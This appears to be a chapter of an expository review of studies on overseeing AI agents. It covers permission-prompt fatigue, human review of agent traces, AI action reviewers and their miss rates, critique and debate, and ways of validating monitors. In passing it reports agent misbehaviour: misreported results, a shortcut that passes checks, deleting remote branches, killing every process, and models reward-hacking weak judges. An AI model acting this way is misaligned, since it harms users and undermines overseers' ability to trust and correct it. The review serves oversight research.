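Publishing agents' records would bring in more readers, but extra readers help only if the rate at which they flag bad runs (d) is well above the rate at which they wrongly flag good ones (f). The attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence about that gap, because nobody could have read the agents' transcripts in time. Most people who use an agent have far less to read, and several studies published in 2026 tested or described how well they check it.

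### Permission prompts

The smallest piece of an agent's work that anyone reviews is a single command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and many developed "approval fatigue", meaning they stopped paying close attention to what they approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported an acceptance rate of 97% in August.

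A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they push back when they are paying attention. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, and a single command gives them much less to disagree with.

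Anthropic also ran an experiment, which provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never actually ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, so the danger was usually recognisable.

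The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary users. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not on what, and they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the figure to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. These reasons don't explain the fall over the session as well, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier than the others.

Psychologists would probably call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, or complacency, the decline in monitoring that comes with relying on automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on both. Complacency is hard to cure by telling people to be more careful, because it is partly reasonable. A tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless,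 and she will nearly always be right.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Even an attentive observer can miss an error, because a dangerous command can look harmless. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone who carefully reads the approval prompt for that command will still approve it unless they know the difference between local and remote branches and notice which kind the command deletes.

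### Reading the trace of a finished task

A trace gives the reviewer more context than a single prompt does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its display shows the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents.

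In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or ask for changes. Leaving aside runs that hit technical trouble or ran out of time, the person and the agent together got these results:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online shopping cart: 1 of 9 attempts wrong
- Listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site: 5 of 10 wrong
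- Working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium: 10 of 12 wrong

These are failures to finish the job correctly, so they include some errors that the participant noticed but couldn't fix.

In the failed pizza order, the agent logged that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this log entry, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided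 to trust it anyway.

Most of these errors were minor steps in a long and repetitive trace. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore designed three kinds of summary for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. A citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants used these summaries to judge whether finished answers were correct, and could always open the full trace.

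| Design | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence, because each design had its own three tasks and the specification's may have been easier. The participants' explanations are more useful. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done much the same. But an agent can open the right page of the right website and still read the wrong line. The flowchart, which concentrated most on the process, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

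Participants also took the presence of evidence as a sign that the answer was right. One accepted a wrong answer after writing that they could see the information they would have relied on.

The third study tested 12 new participants on the ordinary display and a new interface. The new interface kept the trace and added a specification that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

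Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one (g = −0.65). Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18). When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

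The accuracy figures come from 48 answers per display, of which participants judged 37 correctly with the new display and 35 with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display. They rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one, but they also rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new. In the formula, d stayed at 54% while f fell from 8% to zero. These participants resemble the invented "middling" reader, who catches half of the bad runs, but they knew that they were being tested on exactly this skill.

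Twelve people are too few to settle which display is better. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could reduce accuracy moderately or improve it greatly. The interval for the time saved on rejected answers also includes zero, and the one for misplaced confidence only just excludes it. The detection rate is uncertain too, since 13 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 72%. Samples this small can still show that experienced people miss a certain kind of error even when they are looking for it, because a few clear cases are enough to establish that. The participants' comments help explain how it happens.

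### Defects that pass the tests

A larger experiment used computer code, where errors are easier to define. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to build six small functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that triggers no failed test, warning or other visible sign. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

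Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. They readily identified the visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give a percentage for those, and it would mean little because participants had to get the checks to pass before handing in their work.

One silent defect was in a program that added up customers' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, since the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants caught it. Another program was supposed to merge overlapping bookings for the same room, but it also merged back-to-back bookings. Only one of 12 caught that. The overall 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

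Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
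| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the task required, by rerunning the example, rereading the instructions or asking the agent to check its own code. Most of those who missed a defect had looked at the work without checking for anything specific. A log of their activity would have made them look conscientious. In five cases, the evidence was on the participant's screen, but the participant still missed the defect.

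The participants couldn't tell when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and on average they were almost as confident as when they had fixed it. Showing them their results halfway through didn't noticeably improve their self-assessment. So a manager learns very little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure. He may learn more from how long she took, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on the ones they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The researchers also recorded gaze, heart rate and breathing, and none of these reliably distinguished the people who caught a defect from those who didn't.

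People who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend is statistically significant. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. These results fit the view that an observer's ability to evaluate a record depends mainly on what she knows about the work. Leaving the checking to experts would still be risky, because even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the defects.

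Expecting an error seems to help too. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. One said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. But the suspicion may not last. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive. If it holds up, seeing one correct task is enough to undo much of the benefit of seeing a failure, and a reliable agent gets most tasks right.

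The experiment is a limited guide to professional work. The functions were short, most participants were in their twenties, and at least one put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The results also don't include how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so they provide an estimate of d but not of f.

### Checking agents at work

Professionals have more at stake and know their own systems, but they also have deadlines. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All the developers used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

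A good deal of their oversight took place before the agent did anything. They restricted what it could delete, worked out a plan with it, and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. After it finished, they reviewed the result, and for this Dhanorkar and colleagues found four common shortcuts:

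- Judging the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent had followed it
- Treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct
- Skimming the output, the agent's explanations and its summary of changes
- Trusting the agent when the subject was unfamiliar

The experiments give reasons to worry about the first two. Participants in Microsoft's experiment accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and every silent defect in *Looks Fine to Me* passed the tests.

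Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most troubling of the four, because people then check least where they are least able to judge. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more if the agents agreed. Goldman's point about experts also applies to agents, whose agreement is worth little if both are likely to make the same mistake.

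One developer, however, read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues made decisions assuming that the person responsible knew exactly what the code did. Others were willing to let an agent run freely on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, because a developer who checked everything would lose most of the time the agent had saved.

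Interviews can't measure how many errors developers miss when they take these shortcuts. These interviews also took place when developers mostly gave agents small tasks, whose results were easier to review. Anthropic now says its newer models are practical to leave running for hours.

Some of the best evidence that careful experts can catch errors that a check of the output misses comes from a biology laboratory. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a team that tests AI agents on routine analyses. In one task, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group. Its final numbers were close enough to the right ones to pass.

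When the team reviewed how the agent had got its results, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, but with different flies the same shortcut could easily have produced a wrong result. The team caught the shortcut because they knew how their field does this calculation and because they went back over a run that had already passed. An outsider reading the same record might have seen nothing odd.

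The lead researcher also had a quick check for another analysis, which tracked the flies' legs. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so he plotted both and checked that the lines rose and fell in turn. This takes a few seconds and catches gross errors, but it misses other mistakes. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible.

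Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders tended to provide ways to intervene, and sometimes control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. A permission prompt, for example, lets the user stop a command but gives her little help in deciding whether she should.

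A full record at most lets people observe an agent's work, and only if they can get through it. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, and looking up the answer might well be quicker.

### Whether using agents erodes the skill to check them

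Detecting an agent's errors may depend on knowledge of the work, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose this knowledge once an agent does the work for them. Overseeing an agent takes skill in the task, critical judgement and an up-to-date grasp of what the system is doing, all of which people maintain by doing the task. An agent takes over most of the task, so the more people rely on it, the less able they become to oversee it. Newcomers may never acquire the skill.

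The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a system does more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when it fails. A good system rarely fails, and its failures are often difficult, so the operator has to handle hard problems with little preparation.

This is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence it cites for lasting harm to people who use AI is uneven. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that programmers get worse at finding bugs. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study and the laboratory report, so the three works aren't fully independent.

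Dissanayake and colleagues offer some indirect support. Better programmers caught more defects, so programmers whose skills decline should catch fewer. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI said their coding skills were getting rusty because they had AI generate everything. But the experiment compared different people on a single day. Measuring a decline would require following the same reviewers for months or years, which none of these studies did.

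The experiment also offers evidence that people can get better at noticing errors, since participants nearly doubled their detection rate within one session. But they had found out about their mistakes. In ordinary work, a reviewer who misses a silent defect doesn't find out until it causes visible harm, and by then she may not connect it with her review. She therefore gets much more practice at approving work than at finding faults in it.

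Mitchell and colleagues suggest that fatigue could add to the problems of training agents on reviewers' approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. They describe this feedback loop as possible and don't claim to have observed it.

Their remedies include regular work without the agent, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. The most useful one here is to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's dangerous prompt was a planted error. An organisation that did this regularly, and also counted false alarms on work it knew to be good, could estimate d and f for its own reviewers instead of assuming that they notice what they see. The estimate would cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.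 A company where nobody understands access checks won't think to remove one, so it won't learn whether its reviewers would notice.

### Whether better displays would solve the problem

The ordinary trace in the Microsoft studies was long and repetitive, and participants complained about it. The same people might catch far more errors with a display that picked out the few entries that matter.

A list of the agent's assumptions probably helps users notice some errors. Participants liked the list, and two of them used it to find errors in the second study. If the aquarium display had stated "assumes the family does not live in Washington", most users would have known at once whether that was true of them. They can check such an assumption against what they know about their own circumstances, without having to judge the agent's process. One participant also valued the specification because it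 showed what the agent had failed to find, which the confident tone of the other two summaries had hidden.

But the new interface in the third study had all of these features, and its users accepted as many wrong answers as before and were more confident about them. One likely reason is that the display repeated the agent's claims. The researchers prepared the ticks and highlights by hand and deliberately followed the trace, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. A commercial product could avoid the problem only if its ticks were based on something other than the agent's account.

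Omissions are even harder to display. A participant in the third study said they could check whether particular facts were right but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. A display can't highlight a source the agent never opened unless the display's designer knows that the source exists.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help but consider them insufficient. They argue that users seldom engage with every detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or can sway users before they form their own opinion. They add that no interface alone can overcome the fatigue of long sessions or make up for a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. The Microsoft results support the claim that users seldom engage with every detail, but they are weaker evidence about fatigue because each session lasted only an hour.

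In 23 of the 71 cases where participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed a defect, they were willing to check but did so only in a general way. A better display might help most in these cases. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future tools should explain what a passed test establishes and highlight untested requirements. A note reading "refunds not tested" might have been enough for some of the people who missed the billing error to catch it. Nobody has yet tried such notes in an experiment, but they look more promising than showing people more of the trace.

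It would work for the billing program because the instructions mentioned refunds, so software could compare the instructions with the tests. But many requirements never appear in the instructions. A checklist built from the shop owner's request would have listed only a faster page, and the agent's work would have passed because it did make the page faster.

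## Giving the reading to AI reviewers

People tire of approving commands, and three investigators can't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days. Developers therefore give much of the reading to AI reviewers, models that read another model's trace and flag what they find. According to METR (2026), AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use them to monitor agents in training, in tests and in everyday use. In the experiment with planted commands, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 800 dangerous commands that the human testers approved, while the testers blocked six that the reviewer let through. The reviewer's blocking rate also didn't fall as sessions got longer.

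Those commands were clearly dangerous, though. An observer who can't judge an agent's work mostly needs help with less clear cases, and how much a reviewer helps with those depends a lot on what the developer shows it and asks it to decide.

### From a tool call to a verdict

Anthropic describes its reviewer for the coding agent Claude Code. Suppose a user types "cancel my job". The agent searches the jobs running on a shared cluster of computers, picks the one with the closest name and tries to delete it. Before the command runs, the reviewer, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own remarks or the search results.

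The reviewer is instructed to work out what the command would do and whether the user authorised it. It checks the command against more than 20 blocking rules, such as those against irreversible deletion or switching off logs, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against the user's words. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. Here the user never named the job, which might belong to a colleague, so the reviewer should block the deletion.

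The reviewer decides in two stages. First it answers yes or no in a single token, leaning towards blocking. It reasons about the same material in writing and decides again only if its first answer was to block. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

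After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed. The software calls a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had permitted the action. The reviewer has to infer what the user meant, and it might take "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a program) as consent to a command that it has identified as overwriting the project's history.

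Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the sessions and people who choose different modes may also do different work.

### What to show the reviewer

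Anthropic withholds the agent's remarks so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It withholds tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. The reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test set of unauthorised actions when it saw both. Similarly, in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, a reviewing model missed far more violations when it also saw the full reasoning.

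Other tests, including OpenAI's 2025 evaluations and those in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), support showing monitors the reasoning. The 2026 paper studied small models with the looped design reported for Astra. Monitors limited to the models' actions did much worse than monitors that read the reasoning.

These results are compatible because the reviewers were looking for different things. A reviewer can tell that a command to delete a stranger's files is dangerous from the command alone, and the agent's excuses can only distract from that. When a planted cue sways an answer, however, the only evidence may be in the reasoning. Anthropic accepts that the two kinds of review complement each other, but review that relies on reasoning becomes less dependable as models' reasoning gets harder to monitor.

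Reviewing one action at a time can also fail because steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a reviewer that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, though it gives no figures. It classed everything they missed as low in severity, but another judge might have graded one of the misses more harshly. In that case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

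Many errors never reach a reviewer of this kind. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's reviewer, a second agent that approves or denies a coding agent's actions only when the coding agent asks to cross the boundary of its sandbox. Claude Code similarly lets an agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the reviewer, because people can inspect those edits later. The shop owner's agent deleted its security check inside the project, so neither system would have reviewed the deletion.

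Separate AI reviewers read finished code. OpenAI's handles over 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to a summary of the system by ZenML (2025). OpenAI tuned it to raise few false alarms so that developers would keep trusting it, even though this meant missing more bugs. OpenAI's own developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, which suggests the comments are often useful but doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed.

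### A hundred bad actions in a million

When bad actions are rare, even a good reviewer raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are bad, and a reviewer catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

- Bad actions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Good actions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total alerts: 10,089, of which 90, or 0.9%, are real

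A person must still judge each alert, which takes about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, at five minutes each. If she is the middling reader from the earlier example, who recognises half of the bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, she will confirm alerts on 45 of the 100 bad actions and about 500 harmless ones. The company will then act on about 545 reports, of which 92% are wrong.

She may well do worse than that, since she has good reason to expect the next alert to be false. Computer security teams already work under these conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% of people working in security operations centres experience burnout.

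Anthropic's measured rates can replace the invented ones, although the figure of 100 bad actions remains an assumption.

| Reviewer | Bad actions flagged | Good actions flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, first stage only | 93 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |

If a reviewer catches 90 bad actions, it can wrongly flag only 90 good ones, or about one in 11,000, for half of its alerts to be real. Anthropic mostly avoids this problem by sending refusals back to the agent, which usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm. That works when a command has a safer alternative, but it wouldn't settle whether a bank's agent had discriminated against a client.

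The reviewer helps more with the actions it doesn't flag. Before the review, one action in 10,000 is bad. Among the 989,911 unflagged actions, only 10 are bad, or about one in 99,000. In the earlier formula, the absence of a flag multiplies the odds that an action was good by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. For a perfect human reader who samples 2% of runs, the multiplier is about 1.02. The AI reviewer has this advantage because it reads everything. As with the shop owner, though, it may do well on average and still never recognise one kind of fault.

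OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring the company introduced after the Hugging Face attack adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Detectors that are cheap to run check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful models, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for this system without its false-alarm rate.

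### Critiques that point to a flaw

An alert that reads only "suspicious" leaves the person to judge the whole trace, whereas a critique identifies a specific flaw. A critique for the shop owner might point out that the other copy of her security check is gone and suggest the test with two customer accounts, which she can run even though she can't judge the code.

Critiques have a fairly good record in experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. The earlier work also found that larger models became better critics, while their own output became harder to criticise.

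In their own experiments, Elasky and colleagues used weaker models as judges. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. Other judges decided without the critic, for comparison. The experiments measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores on right and wrong answers so that a judge that approves everything does badly. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In those three pairs, the judges' rate of approving wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points.

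In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims, for instance by trying an input that was supposed to break the program. In the other pairs, judges checked much less once a critic had responded, and treated its disagreement itself as evidence. If a judge simply believes the critic, she has moved her trust from one model to another. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern resembles what happened when Microsoft's participants saw green ticks beside an agent's claims.

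One critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

### A debate, step by step

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and each criticises the other's case. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a capable opponent will discredit a false claim more easily than a true one.

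Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One was supersonic flight:

1. The judge chooses between two statements about US policy in the 1970s. One is that it restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, the other that it concentrated on exploratory research. She rates her confidence from 0 to 100.
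2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each receive one statement to defend. Each writes up to 100 words without seeing what the other is writing.
3. Each reads the other's argument and replies. The debate ends after three turns each.
4. The judge reads the transcript, chooses again and gives a new confidence rating.

The first statement is true. A judge who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will probably favour the second at first. If the debater defending the first mentions Concorde, the judge may recognise the name and change her mind.

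Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate improved judges' accuracy and one-sided advice didn't, but even after a debate, judges were only a little better than chance. The accuracy of a weighted vote combining several people's answers rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

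AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments were just as mixed. Carro and colleagues recount that in 2024 Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. The same year, another team used weak models as judges on a wide range of tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat having the judges answer directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a further finding from 2024 that judges agreed with a single adviser more often, and became less accurate, as the adviser got stronger.

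Elasky and colleagues infer that some of debate's benefit came from supplying evidence the judge lacked. Such evidence would help an observer whose record is limited, like the vault owner who sees only camera images. Someone who has the agent's full trace but can't evaluate it is in a position closer to that of the judges in the second 2024 experiment, where the gains were smaller.

A less combative format than debate might suit the observer better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together and compared this with debate. With the weakest judge, cooperation did 6.3% better on average, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models, and two models that agree may share a mistake.

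Developers also use AI judges in training, where the model has thousands of chances to learn what persuades them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another wrote a critique, and in some versions of the experiment the first copy replied. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received 0.75 points and the critic 0.25.

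Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak (74.7%, compared with 72.6%) and stayed close to it. Training on the known right answers gave 77.3%. The critic could exploit the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also leaves less room to explain a subtle objection.

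### When nobody can find the faulty step

Critique and debate both depend on someone finding the flaw and showing it to the judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", which defeat both methods. Such an argument reaches a wrong conclusion, but the judge cannot identify any step as the mistake.

Suppose an agent argues in 200 steps that a company owes no tax on a foreign sale. The critic has calculated the tax by another method and knows the conclusion is false, but can't find the bad step. The judge considers each step 99.5% likely to be right. If she asks the critic which step is wrong, it can only guess, and it will almost certainly pick a sound one. She then rules for the agent. Yet small doubts add up, as in the 1,000-step proof. If the errors are independent, her own estimates imply about a 63% chance that at least one step is wrong.

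She can't fix this by accepting "one of these steps must be wrong" as an objection, because a critic could then defeat every long argument, including correct ones. Kempe's false proof about map colouring was a milder case, since Heawood eventually found the flaw and could show it to other mathematicians.

One reply is to change the critic's task. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second model doesn't need to know where the error is. This is a theoretical result, and Elasky and colleagues treat it separately from the formats they tested. They also note that a 2025 sketch of how debate training could make AI systems honest still relies on an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

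Another option is to test the conclusion. A critic who finds an input that makes a program fail has shown that the program is wrong, however many plausible steps led to it. Similarly, the shop owner's two logins would disprove the claim that the check was a duplicate. But this works only when somebody can test the outcome, and for a tax opinion the test may be an audit several years later.

### Who checks the reviewer

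METR couldn't tell how reliable its own AI monitors were because it had no runs with known answers to test them on, so it built a set called MALT from transcripts that people reviewed and labelled (METR, 2025). MALT includes examples of cheating and deliberate underperformance, some naturally occurring and some prompted by METR, along with runs that human reviewers confirmed were harmless. With known answers, a developer can measure an AI reviewer's d and f on far more cases than a person would sit through.

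Planted errors serve the same purpose. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its reviewer against the ones it missed. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to them. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

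Such rates depend heavily on the choice of cases. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions that an employee had refused or that were flagged afterwards. The sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which are probably harder to catch. Even without this problem, the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test of the same reviewer, with a miss rate of 81%. The test's designers placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so that the reviewer had to work out exactly how far the user's permission extended. Some actions never went to the reviewer, but it missed 70% of the bad ones that did. BestHub points out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the cases were deliberately ambiguous. A user would have to know how ambiguous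 her own requests are to tell which figure is closer to her situation.

Testing a reviewer against known answers also requires someone who knows the answers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automated code reviewer as one check among several on code that people no longer have time to read. In a talk of the same name, an OpenAI researcher said the company had hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate the reviewer, but they still found it very hard to say whether a given comment was correct. The reviewer often lacks the developer's intentions and the full environment, so it has to guess too.

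As with Goldman's experts, a second reviewer helps only if it is at least partly independent of the first. If two reviewers each miss 17% of bad actions and their misses are independent, only 2.9% of bad actions will get past both, while false alarms will roughly double. But Anthropic's reviewer is a Claude model that checks Claude agents, and in METR's investigation a second analyst running on the same model made the first one's misjudgement worse.

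Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, and none of the ways of combining their verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. When copies of one model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In panels of different models, this pattern reversed, which is a reason to use reviewers from different developers. But those developers' models learn from much of the same text, so they may still miss the same problems, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal this.

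## Looking inside the model

The traces, summaries and critiques that AI reviewers use are all text, and models wrote most of it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, can provide evidence not written by the agent.

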